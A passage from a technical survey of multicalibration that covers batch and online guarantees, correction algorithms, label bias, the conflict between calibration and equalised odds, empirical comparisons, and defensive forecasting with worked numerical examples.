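| Guarantee | Small error on the whole population | Small error on the record so far |
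| Main difficulty | The sample may not resemble the population | The outcomes may follow no stable pattern |

A batch guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same population. If the climate changes, the forecaster who keeps saying 0.8 on the coast and 0.4 in the hills will no longer be calibrated, but an online forecaster can adjust its predictions.

When the cases are independent draws, we can turn an online method into a batch predictor. We run the method once through a sample of $T$ cases and save the rule $q_t$ that it used in each round. For any context $x$, not only the one that came up in round $t$, $q_t(x)$ is the distribution from which the method would have drawn its forecast. For a new case, we pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and draw a forecast from that round's rule. For example, if $T = 3$ and the rules give forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the coast, a new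 coastal day gets each of these with probability 1/3.

This works because the method fixed $q_t$ before it saw case $t$. To that rule, case $t$ was a fresh draw from the population, so its expected contribution to the error is the rule's population error. The differences between the actual and expected contributions form a martingale, as in the argument about the forecaster's private draws, and they average out. For any test $h$,

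$$\text{population error on } h \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)}{T} ,$$

with a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a bounded test. A finite class adds only a logarithmic factor.

Replacing this distribution with its mean (0.67 in the example) can change the error on tests that depend on the forecast, so the predictor has to draw its forecast at random from the distribution. Two people with identical records can therefore get different forecasts, which is awkward for a fairness method. Lu and colleagues use the same conversion to forecast several quantities at once, and Okoroafor uses it when the class of groups is too large to list.

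For a finite class of bounded tests, an online error of order $\sqrt{T}$ becomes a population error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. As Farina and Perdomo note, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The binned error, which sums absolute values, takes more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes 10,000 samples on the unbinned measure and a million on the binned one. The original 2018 algorithm's guarantee, when converted to the binned measure, requires $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples.

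Calibration without groups is much easier in the batch setting than online. A batch learner can estimate the average outcome from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and predict that average for everyone. A fixed number of groups doesn't change the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$, because the learner can split the population by group membership and estimate the average in each part. But ten overlapping groups can create 1,024 parts, so this method is impractical for a rich collection of groups.

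### Why correcting a failed test improves accuracy

In the ten-day record, the total residual on the coast is $+1$ over five days, so the forecasts there were too low by 0.2 on average. Raising them from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the coast's squared error from 1.0 to 0.8. Lowering the forecasts in the hills to 0.4 cuts the squared error there from 1.4 to 1.2, so the total squared error falls from 2.4 to 2.0.

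The same thing happens with any failed test. Write $r_t$ for the residuals and $h_t$ for the weights, and add $\eta h_t$ to each forecast. The new squared error is

$$\sum_t (r_t - \eta h_t)^2 = \sum_t r_t^2 - 2\eta\sum_t h_t r_t + \eta^2\sum_t h_t^2 .$$

The best choice is $\eta = \sum h_t r_t / \sum h_t^2$, which lowers the squared error by

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_t h_t r_t\bigr)^2}{\sum_t h_t^2} .$$

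For the coast test this is $1^2/5 = 0.2$. The test that is $+1$ on the coast and $-1$ in the hills has a total of 2, so correcting it gains $2^2/10 = 0.4$ and makes both changes at once.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build their algorithm from such corrections. It starts with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone, looks for a category whose average residual is too large, shifts the forecasts in that category, and repeats until it finds none. A shift moves people into other bins and can spoil calibration there, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops.

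The algorithm stops because every correction reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, which is at most 1/4 at the start. If the algorithm knew every average exactly, correcting a category with a fraction $\beta$ of the population and an average residual above $\alpha$ would reduce this distance by more than $\alpha^2\beta$. If a shift takes a forecast outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end reduces the distance further. For multiaccuracy, $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$, so there are fewer than $1/(4\alpha^2\gamma)$ corrections. For multicalibration, $\beta$ can be as small as $\alpha\lambda\gamma$, so the limit is $1/(4\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$. With all three parameters at 0.1, the limits are 250 and 25,000. The paper's proof allows for estimated averages, which gives limits of the same form with larger constants.

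The number of groups doesn't appear in either limit. The finished predictor is a list of instructions such as "if the person is in group $S$ and the current forecast is in bin $B_i$, add 0.03", so it can be short even if $C$ is huge.

Each correction changes the categories that the algorithm checks next, so estimating all the averages from one sample could lead it to overfit to that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this risk with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's data can influence the estimates.

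The algorithm can also start from an existing predictor. The paper proves that one can make any predictor $\alpha$-multicalibrated while raising its average squared distance from the true probabilities by less than $6\alpha$. If the corrections change the forecasts a lot, this distance falls. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.01$, for example, an average squared change of 0.09 in the forecasts guarantees that the distance falls by at least 0.04.

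*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) gives two reasons why multicalibration, unlike many fairness conditions, doesn't reduce accuracy. First, the true probabilities satisfy it, so it never rules out the best possible predictor. Second, the algorithm isn't restricted to a fixed type of model, so it can add whatever corrections the groups require.

### The cost of finding a failed group

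At each step, the algorithm must find a group on which the forecasts are miscalibrated. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which is too slow for many rich collections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that searching faster is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to the known problem of weak agnostic learning.

A weak agnostic learner receives cases with labels between $-1$ and $1$. If some function in the class has a correlation above $\rho$ with the labels, the learner must return a function, possibly from outside the class, whose correlation with the labels is above a smaller number $\tau$. Correlation means the average product of the function's value and the label.

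Such a learner can find corrections to the forecasts. For each bin, we label the people in it with half their residuals and everyone else with 0. A group with a large total residual in that bin correlates with these labels or their negatives, so the learner must return a function that correlates with them too. This function may not be one of the groups, but moving the forecasts in its direction still lowers the squared error.

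Conversely, we can use a method for training multicalibrated predictors to build a weak agnostic learner. We train a predictor on the labels, with forecasts between $-1$ and $1$, and return the sign of each forecast. If some function in the class correlates with the labels, then the average label is well away from zero either overall or within that function's group. In the first case, a constant function is enough. In the second, multicalibrated forecasts have to reflect the group's average, so their signs also correlate with the labels.

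Agnostic learning is hard for many classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the equivalence therefore implies that the running time of any general method for multicalibration must grow as some power of the number of groups.

### Biased data

The most serious objection to multicalibration as a fairness condition is that it treats recorded outcomes as the truth. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide, unfairly, that members of a minority have violated their parole. Suppose 20 percent of parolees in every group commit violations, but the police record violations for 30 percent of those in the minority. A forecast of 0.3 for the minority then has an average residual of zero, while a forecast of 0.2, the true rate, fails the test.

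More groups or finer bins can't help with biased labels, since every test compares the forecasts with those same labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that fairness papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. It proposes detecting such bias in human decisions with a method from psychology that requires a separate source of ground truth.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out to prevent only the discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from given data, and they call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration leaves open. They also accept that preferential treatment may be right even when the data are accurate, for instance if past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, and suggest that one could adjust a multicalibrated predictor afterwards to provide it. It is reasonable to treat these problems separately, but it means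 that a multicalibrated predictor is not necessarily fair. A lender or a court would have to examine its records before giving the guarantee much weight.

### Equal error rates

Another common idea of fairness is that errors should fall equally on different groups. One version, called balance, requires that the people who turn out to have the outcome get the same average forecast in each group, and likewise for those who don't. Equalised odds is a similar condition for yes-or-no predictions.

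The conflict between calibration and equalised odds became famous through COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that the news organisation ProPublica accused Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, of racial discrimination because the score violated equalised odds. Northpointe answered that the score was calibrated. Kleinberg and co-authors, and separately Chouldechova, then proved that no score can satisfy both conditions except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the outcome in both groups. Multicalibration requires calibration on each group, so it conflicts with equalised odds in the same way.

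Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example about rain. A year in advance, an algorithm forecasts a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and 0.2 for each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The total residual is zero in both cities, but balance fails because the average forecast for dry days was 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The mayor of A complains that the city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's. The reply is that nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

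Forecasting 0.5 for both cities would satisfy balance, but it would leave total residuals of $+3$ in A and $-3$ in B and raise the squared error from 3.2 to 5.0. The paper gives a medical example of the same problem. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so a genetics company that lowered their predicted risks to equalise error rates would not be helping them.

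The defence is convincing when the uncertainty is real and the outcomes are recorded fairly. It is weaker in criminal justice, where the records are disputed. A risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can also harm its subject, since a defendant who would not have reoffended may go to prison. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* also cites work showing that constraints on error rates can improve accuracy when the training data are corrupted, because they undo part of the corruption. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues themselves say that equalising error rates is sometimes the better choice.

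### People outside the chosen groups

Multicalibration protects only groups in $C$. If a bank's data record only whether applicants belong to the community, no group in $C$ can separate reliable borrowers from the rest, and giving every member the community's average repayment rate still satisfies multicalibration. Groups smaller than $\gamma$ get no guarantee. Even in a protected group, the guarantee exempts a fraction $\alpha$ of the members, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the forecasts for one member in ten can be arbitrarily bad.

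The set of groups has to be limited, because calibration on every conceivable group would require perfect knowledge of the true probabilities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit it to groups that could have been identified efficiently from the data. Members of a group that does better than forecast may simply have been lucky if the group can be picked out only in hindsight, but the algorithm should have found the group if a simple rule would have picked it out in advance. This limit is sensible, but it depends on what someone chose to record. It can also leave unequal treatment that averages don't reveal. *Bias Begets Bias* points out that scores can vary more for one group than for another even when both pass the calibration test.

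### Does post-processing help in practice?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They tested the 2018 algorithm and a family of game-based algorithms from Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023). They compared these with ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression, which applies the same increasing function to every forecast and ignores the groups.

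The next table gives some of their results on MEPS, a survey of medical visits with about 11,000 records. The figures are the worst group's calibration error per case, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Original model | No post-processing | 2018 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
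| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Models that were already well calibrated gained little or nothing. The neural network's only improvement, from 0.086 to 0.076, was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine, which are often badly calibrated, improved a lot. The 2018 algorithm produced the same error and accuracy (0.835) for every original model, probably because its best setting used all the data for post-processing and left none for training the model. The neural network had an accuracy of 0.864 without the algorithm.

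Results were better on text and images, where the 2018 algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For one image model, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that classified online comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues also found that the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and recommended trying ordinary calibration first.

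The squared-error argument helps to explain these results. If a model fails a test, its loss can be lowered, so a model that has already minimised its loss over a rich set of functions will fail few tests. This depends on which functions the model can express. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting*, random forests often had a lower squared error than a linear model but a larger bias within groups. The linear model used the group labels as inputs, and fitting it makes the residuals uncorrelated with its inputs. Without those labels, its group biases grew.

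Later studies partly support Hansen and colleagues. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also finds that isotonic regression is a strong baseline, but in most cases the paper's group measure detects much more miscalibration than the overall measure does. According to the paper, group measures mostly reflect chance unless they are adjusted for noise.

The largest deployment of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which needs no list of groups. It repeatedly trains small decision trees on the features and the current forecast. A tree that splits on both can act as a test that multiplies a group indicator by a forecast-bin indicator. The method stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, so it leaves the original model unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

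On 11 public datasets, with a very large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad lowered multicalibration error by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the 2018 algorithm. In live tests at Meta, it beat Platt scaling, another ordinary calibration method, on 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7 percent and overall ECE for 86 percent. The median reduction in log loss was 1.4 percent.

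Tax and colleagues say that this contradicts the 2024 findings about isotonic regression and about a trade-off with accuracy, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. Their public experiments all start from logistic regression, so some of the gain may come from adding a more flexible model on top. Their measure reflects how strong the statistical evidence of miscalibration is for the worst group, so it grows with the size of the dataset even if the errors stay the same. The results from Meta's own models concern overall accuracy and calibration, so they are good evidence that the method is useful but little evidence about whether it made the forecasts fairer to any particular group.

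Many of Meta's engineers also struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect, a choice the theory assumes has already been made.

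## How can a forecaster meet the requirement whatever the outcomes?

A forecaster who mixes 0.49 and 0.5 nearly passes the threshold test but can fail others. To handle a whole class of tests, Farina and Perdomo use a no-regret learner to pick one test each round, based on the record so far. The forecaster only has to pass that test. If the learner picks well, passing each round's test keeps the error small on every test in the class.

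### The reduction

Each round has four steps:

1. Nature reveals the context $x_t$.
2. The learner picks a test $h_t$ from $H$.
3. The forecaster announces a distribution $D_t$ that satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[h_t(x_t, p)\cdot(y - p)\bigr] \le \varepsilon_t \quad\text{for every } y \in \mathcal{Y} .$$
4. The outcome $y_t$ appears. Each test $h$ now has a value for the round,
$$e_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[h(x_t, p)\cdot(y_t - p)\bigr],$$
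and the learner pays a loss of $-e_t(h_t)$. It also finds out what every other test would have cost.

The values $e_t(h)$ add up to the multicalibration error on $h$. Because the loss is the negative of the value, the learner tends to pick tests on which the forecaster currently has large errors.

Step 3 is an expected variational inequality, or EVI. A solution to an ordinary variational inequality is a single point $p$ with $S(p)\cdot(y-p) \le 0$ for every $y$, where $S$ is a given function. There may be no such point if $S$ has jumps. In the threshold test, for example, any one forecast fails for one of the two outcomes. A solution to an EVI can be a distribution over points, and the inequality only has to hold in expectation, up to a small error $\varepsilon$.

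The proof that this works takes two lines. By the definition of regret, for any test $h$ in the class,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[-e_t(h_t)\bigr] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[-e_t(h)\bigr] = \mathrm{MCErr}_T(h) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t(h_t) .$$

The EVI holds for every possible outcome, so it holds for the one that occurred, and $e_t(h_t) \le \varepsilon_t$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h) \le \mathrm{Regret}_T(h) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t .$$

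The learner gains at most $\varepsilon_t$ in each round, and a learner with low regret gains nearly as much in total as the best fixed test would have. So no fixed test could have gained much either.

Setting $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$ keeps the sum of the EVI errors below 2 over any number of rounds. The regret is then the only term that matters, and it depends on the class and the learner.

### Solving the inequality

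For binary outcomes, the forecaster can solve the EVI by looking for a change of sign. Write $S(p) = h_t(x_t, p)$ for the chosen test in today's context. There are three cases:

- If $S(1) \ge 0$, forecast 1. The residual can't be positive, so $S(1)(y - 1) \le 0$.
- If $S(0) \le 0$, forecast 0. The residual can't be negative, so $S(0)(y - 0) \le 0$.
- Otherwise $S(0)$ is positive and $S(1)$ is negative, so $S$ changes sign somewhere in between. On a grid of forecasts, there are two neighbours $a < b$ with $S(a) > 0$ and $S(b) \le 0$.

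In the last case, the forecaster mixes $a$ and $b$, giving each a probability proportional to the size of $S$ at the other. This makes the average of $S$ zero, so the outcome drops out of the expectation. For example, suppose that $S(0.30) = 0.6$ and $S(0.31) = -0.2$. The forecaster says 0.30 with probability $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and 0.31 with probability 0.75. If it rains, the expected value of the test is

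$$0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.70 \;-\; 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.69 = 0.0015 ,$$

and if it stays dry, it is also 0.0015. The mixture of 0.49 and 0.5 was the simplest solution of this kind. Hu and colleagues use the same two-point construction in their algorithm. Repeated halving finds the neighbours quickly: on a grid with 1,024 steps, ten evaluations of $S$ after the first two are enough.

A solution still exists when outcomes are vectors, even though there is no left and right to search between. If Nature had to reveal the probabilities of the outcomes first, the forecaster could announce the average outcome, and the expected value of any test would be zero. By the minimax theorem, some distribution over forecasts does about as well without that information.

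One way to find a solution to the EVI is to run a second no-regret learner, this time over the forecasts. It proposes points $p_1, \dots, p_k$ in sequence. After each $p_j$ it receives the vector $S(p_j)$, which assigns a reward of $S(p_j)\cdot y$ to any point $y$. Its regret relative to a fixed $y$ is therefore $\sum_j S(p_j)\cdot(y - p_j)$. Dividing by $k$ gives the left side of the EVI for a uniform mixture of the $k$ points, so the mixture solves the EVI with error $\mathrm{Regret}_k/k$. Since regret typically grows like $\sqrt{k}$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ proposals.

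A faster method from 2025, based on the ellipsoid algorithm, works even if $S$ has jumps. Its running time grows polynomially with the dimension and only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. An earlier algorithm by Noarov and co-authors, called unbiased prediction, used the slower method with precision $1/t$ in round $t$, which takes about $t^2$ proposals in that round and on the order of $T^3$ altogether. Farina and Perdomo show that the same algorithm with the faster method needs only about $T \log T$ steps, apart from factors for the number of tests and the dimension. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 92,000 steps instead of a trillion.

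### The inequality is unavoidable

The converse result shows that anyone who has a multicalibrated forecaster for $H$ can use it to solve the EVI for any test $h$ in $H$ and any context $x$. Even a cleverer forecaster therefore can't avoid EVIs.

To do so, they play the part of Nature. They show the forecaster the same context $x$ in every round and look at the distribution $D_t$. They then choose the outcome $y_t$ that makes the test's value as large as possible. For rain, this means $y_t = 1$ if the average of $h(x,p)$ under $D_t$ is positive and $y_t = 0$ otherwise. No fixed outcome $y$ could have given a larger total, so

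$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[h(x,p)\cdot(y-p)\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)}{T} \quad\text{for every } y \in \mathcal{Y} .$$

The left side is the value of the test under a uniform mixture of $D_1, \dots, D_T$. That mixture therefore solves the EVI with an error that tends to zero. If the multicalibration error is $\sqrt{T}$, reaching a precision of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds.

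So if the class has an efficient learner, efficient multicalibration is possible exactly when the class's EVIs can be solved efficiently. Farina and Perdomo modelled this result on a 2008 theorem of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks about a stronger kind of regret. That theorem uses fixed points where this result uses EVIs.

### A finite list of tests: Hedge

For a list of $n$ tests, the standard learner is Hedge, which also goes by the name multiplicative weights. It gives each test $h^{(i)}$ a weight $\lambda_t^{(i)}$, starting with equal weights that sum to 1, and its choice in each round is the mixture

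$$h_t = \lambda_t^{(1)} h^{(1)} + \dots + \lambda_t^{(n)} h^{(n)} .$$

After the outcome, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the test's value and rescales the weights to sum to 1 again:

$$\lambda_{t+1}^{(i)} \;\propto\; \lambda_t^{(i)}\,\exp\bigl(\eta\, e_t(h^{(i)})\bigr) .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. Tests with a large running error gain weight, so they have more influence on the next forecast.

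Suppose there are four tests. The first gives weight $+1$ to forecasts below 1/2, the second gives them $-1$, and both give 0 to all other forecasts. The third and fourth do the same for forecasts from 1/2 up. So far the total residual is $+3$ for the low forecasts and $-1$ for the high ones, so on average the low forecasts have been too low and the high ones too high. With $\eta = 0.1$, the tests' weights in the mixture are proportional to $e^{0.3}$, $e^{-0.3}$, $e^{-0.1}$ and $e^{0.1}$. The mixture $h_t$ is then about $+0.149$ for every low forecast and $-0.049$ for every high one.

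The sign changes at 1/2, so on a grid of hundredths the forecaster says 0.49 with probability 0.25 and 0.50 with probability 0.75. It chooses the low forecast less often because low forecasts have the worse record. If it now rains, the positive low test has value $0.25 \times 0.51 \approx 0.13$ and the positive high test has value $0.75 \times 0.50 \approx 0.38$, so both gain weight.

The error bound has a short proof, along the lines of an argument that Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, use for a more general game. Assume that each test's value in a round lies between $-1$ and $1$ and that $\eta \le 1$. Let $M_t^{(i)}$ be the running error on test $i$ after $t$ rounds, and let

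$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\bigl(\eta M_t^{(i)}\bigr) .$$

At the start, $W_0 = n$. Since $e^z \le 1 + z + z^2$ for $z$ between $-1$ and $1$, and since Hedge's weights are the terms of $W_{t-1}$ divided by their sum,

$$W_t \;\le\; W_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \eta\, e_t(h_t) + \eta^2\bigr) \;\le\; W_{t-1}\,\exp(\eta\varepsilon_t + \eta^2) .$$

The second step uses the EVI. After $T$ rounds, $W_T$ is at most $n\exp(\eta\sum_t\varepsilon_t + \eta^2 T)$. No single term of $W_T$ exceeds the whole sum, so taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

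$$\max_i M_T^{(i)} \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \eta T + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t .$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$ makes the first two terms equal, so the bound becomes $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$ plus the EVI errors. For 1,000 tests and 10,000 rounds, the square-root term is about 526, or 0.053 per round. For a million rounds, the per-round figure falls to 0.005.

The error is linear in the test, so the bound also holds for every mixture of the $n$ tests. If the list is symmetric, meaning it contains the negative of each test, the bound limits errors in both directions.

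If none of the tests depends on the forecast $p$, the function $S$ is constant for the day, so the forecaster says 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Tests on groups alone therefore produce forecasts of certain rain or certain dryness, which switch back and forth so that the errors cancel within each group. These forecasts meet the standard, but the standard is weak. The class must include tests that depend on $p$ if the forecasts are to be moderate.

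### Infinitely many tests: features and kernels

A class with infinitely many members needs some structure. The most useful kind starts from a list of features $\Phi(x,p)$, which are functions of the context and the forecast, and takes all their weighted sums as tests:

$$h_\theta(x,p) = \theta\cdot\Phi(x,p) ,$$

where the vector $\theta$ holds the weights. If the features are all the products of powers of the variables up to some degree, these tests are the polynomials up to that degree.

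Here the forecaster doesn't need to track each test. It is enough to keep one vector of running errors on the features,

$$V_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_s}\bigl[\Phi(x_s, p)(y_s - p)\bigr] ,$$

because the error on $h_\theta$ is $\theta\cdot V_T$. Now let the learner be follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the $\theta$ that would have collected the most so far, minus a penalty for its size. If $\theta$ ranges over a ball, the pick always points in the direction of $V_{t-1}$. So, apart from a positive factor, the chosen test is

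$$S_t(p) = \Phi(x_t, p)\cdot V_{t-1} .$$

A positive factor doesn't change which distributions solve the EVI exactly. The forecaster can therefore work with $S_t$ directly and forget about the learner.

Perdomo and Recht call $S_t$ the summary function, and their analysis needs no theory of regret. The squared length of the error vector changes in each round by

$$\|V_t\|^2 - \|V_{t-1}\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[S_t(p)(y_t - p)\bigr] + \bigl\|V_t - V_{t-1}\bigr\|^2 .$$

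The EVI makes the first term on the right zero or negative, whatever the outcome. If the features have length at most $M$, the second term is at most $M^2$. So $\|V_T\|$ is at most $M\sqrt{T}$, and the error on any test $h_\theta$ is at most $\|\theta\| M\sqrt{T}$ in absolute value.

If the features vary continuously with the forecast, so does $S_t$, and for binary outcomes a single forecast solves the EVI. That forecast is 1 if $S_t(1) \ge 0$ and 0 if $S_t(0) \le 0$. Otherwise, it is a point $p$ where $S_t(p) = 0$. Perdomo and Recht call this procedure anticorrelation search. The forecaster doesn't need to randomise, which agrees with Kakade and Foster's result that deterministic forecasts can pass continuous tests.

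If we multiply out the definition of $S_t$ for such forecasts, the features appear only in inner products:

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} K\bigl((x_t,p),(x_s,p_s)\bigr)(y_s - p_s), \qquad K(z,z') = \Phi(z)\cdot\Phi(z') .$$

The function $K$ is a kernel. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* notes that a kernel is usually interpreted as a measure of similarity. $S_t(p)$ is then a sum of past residuals, weighted by how similar each round's context and forecast are to today's context and a candidate forecast $p$. If the sum is positive at $p$, forecasts in similar situations have been too low. The forecaster looks for a $p$ at which the errors from similar rounds cancel.

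A kernel can represent infinitely many features, as long as $K$ has a formula. The corresponding tests form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions in which each function has a size, or norm, that replaces $\|\theta\|$ in the error bound. With suitable kernels, these spaces include decision trees and, for forecasts of a single number, all the Lipschitz tests of smooth calibration.

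When the number of features is moderate, listing them often takes less computation than using a kernel. With 20 context variables and the forecast, there are 2,024 products of degree up to 3. If the forecaster stores the vector $V_{t-1}$, each evaluation of $S_t$ takes about 2,024 multiplications, regardless of the number of past rounds. A kernel for the same products takes about 21 multiplications for each past round, so it needs less computation only for roughly the first hundred rounds.

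### Defensive forecasting

This kernel method is older than the term "multicalibration". Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced it in *Defensive forecasting* (2005) and called the algorithm K29. They described forecasting as a game between Forecaster and Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. They started with a law of probability, such as the law of large numbers, and looked for forecasts that would make it hold on the actual record. The first derivation of K29 was informal. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* later derived it more directly from the weak law of large numbers and extended the approach to outcomes with several categories.

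Defensive forecasting combines strategies for Skeptic, whereas prediction from expert advice combines strategies for Forecaster. Each of Skeptic's strategies would profit from a particular kind of forecasting error and serves as a test function. Hedge mixes a finite list of these strategies.

Farina and Perdomo prove that K29 is a special case of their reduction, with follow-the-regularised-leader as the learner. Vovk called K29's guarantee "resolution", but it is the same as the reduction's guarantee, online multicalibration for the functions in the kernel's space. A forecaster who says 0.6 both on the coast and in the hills can be calibrated overall but fail to resolve the difference between the places.

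### Five days by hand

The simplest interesting case has two features, the constant 1 and the forecast itself, so $\Phi = (1, p)$. The tests are all functions of the form $a + bp$. Let $A$ be the running total of the residuals and $B$ the running total of the forecast times the residual. The summary function is then

$$S_t(p) = A + Bp .$$

Suppose that the first five days are dry, wet, wet, dry and wet. The rule gives the following forecasts.

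| Day | $S_t(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Residual | New $A$ | New $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | $-1 - p$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | $-p$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | $1 - p$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | $-2p$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | $1 - 2p$ | 1/2 | | | | |

On day 1 there are no past errors, so $S_1$ is zero everywhere, the condition $S_1(1) \ge 0$ holds, and the forecast is 1. On day 2, $S_2(1) = -2$ and $S_2(0) = -1$ are both negative, so the forecast is 0. On day 4, $S_4(1) = 0$, which is enough for a forecast of 1. Day 6 is the first day on which neither 0 nor 1 qualifies as the forecast, because $S_6(0) = 1$ and $S_6(1) = -1$. The forecast is then the root of $1 - 2p = 0$, which is 1/2.

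The first five forecasts were as wrong as possible, yet the totals are small. The squared length of the error vector is $1^2 + (-2)^2 = 5$. Each day can add at most $(1 + p^2)$ times the squared residual, so the limit after five days is $2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7$. On day 6, the squared length rises to 5.3125 whether or not it rains, because the root makes the term that depends on the outcome zero.

Dawid's threshold rule, under which it rains whenever the forecast is below 1/2, produces these same outcomes against this forecaster. If the rule continued for 1,000 days, the errors on the tests $1$ and $p$ would each stay below $\sqrt{2 \times 1000} \approx 45$ in absolute value. But the error on the sharp threshold test would be at least 500, as it would be for any deterministic forecaster. Defensive forecasting with these two features protects only against errors that a straight line in $p$ can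 detect.

With the constant feature alone, $S_t$ doesn't depend on $p$, and every forecast is 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht show that this version, started with a forecast of 0, then predicts each day whatever happened the day before. When wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, its total on the test $p$ is $-T/2$, so adding the second feature rules out this strategy.

Further features let the forecast depend on context. Suppose one feature is 1 on the coast and 0 in the hills, and the running totals are $+1$ for the constant, $-4$ for the forecast and $+1$ for the coast. For a day in the hills, the summary function is $1 - 4p$, so the forecast is 1/4. For a day on the coast, it is $2 - 4p$, so the forecast is 1/2. The forecaster gives the coast a higher chance of rain because past forecasts there were too low.

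### Classes too large to list

The first algorithms for online multicalibration in its modern sense took a finite list of groups and processed every group in each round. In *Online Multivalid Learning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm whose error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They adapted Fudenberg and Levine's proof of ordinary calibration, which keeps a sum of squared errors small. A sum of squares would have made the error grow polynomially with the number of groups, so they used exponentials instead, much like $W_t$ above. Lee and colleagues later rederived the algorithm with explicit weights on one test for each combination of group, bin and sign. For 1,000 groups and ten bins there are 20,000 tests, and over a million rounds their bound on the largest expected error in any group and bin is about 0.013 per round, plus a small rounding term.

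The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues is slow when there are many groups. Each round takes time proportional to the number of groups, or at best to the number that contain the current case. If each group is defined by the values of four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 63 million groups, and each person belongs to 3.9 million of them. The error bound stays reasonable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, which is only 18, but every forecast requires millions of updates. The method also isn't defined for an infinite class, such as all linear functions.

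The alternative is an oracle-efficient method, which only calls another algorithm, the oracle, that can learn or search over the class, and so never lists the class itself. The oracle may do this quickly. For linear functions, for example, gradient descent adjusts a vector of coefficients without comparing the functions one by one.

Garg and colleagues gave the first such method for online multicalibration. Their oracle is an online learner that predicts the outcome with low squared error, and they run a separate copy for each forecast value. If some function in the class correlates with the residuals on the rounds with forecast $v$, adding a multiple of it to $v$ would reduce the squared error on those rounds. So a forecaster is multicalibrated if no such adjustment would reduce its squared error. The error rates were poor, and they asked whether an oracle-efficient method could reduce the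 error to the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, or $\sqrt{T}$ in total.

Three later papers show how to meet the requirement, each for a different form of the error. The table shows how the total error grows over $T$ rounds, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class.

| Method | Form of the error | Growth | What it calls |
|---|---|---|---|
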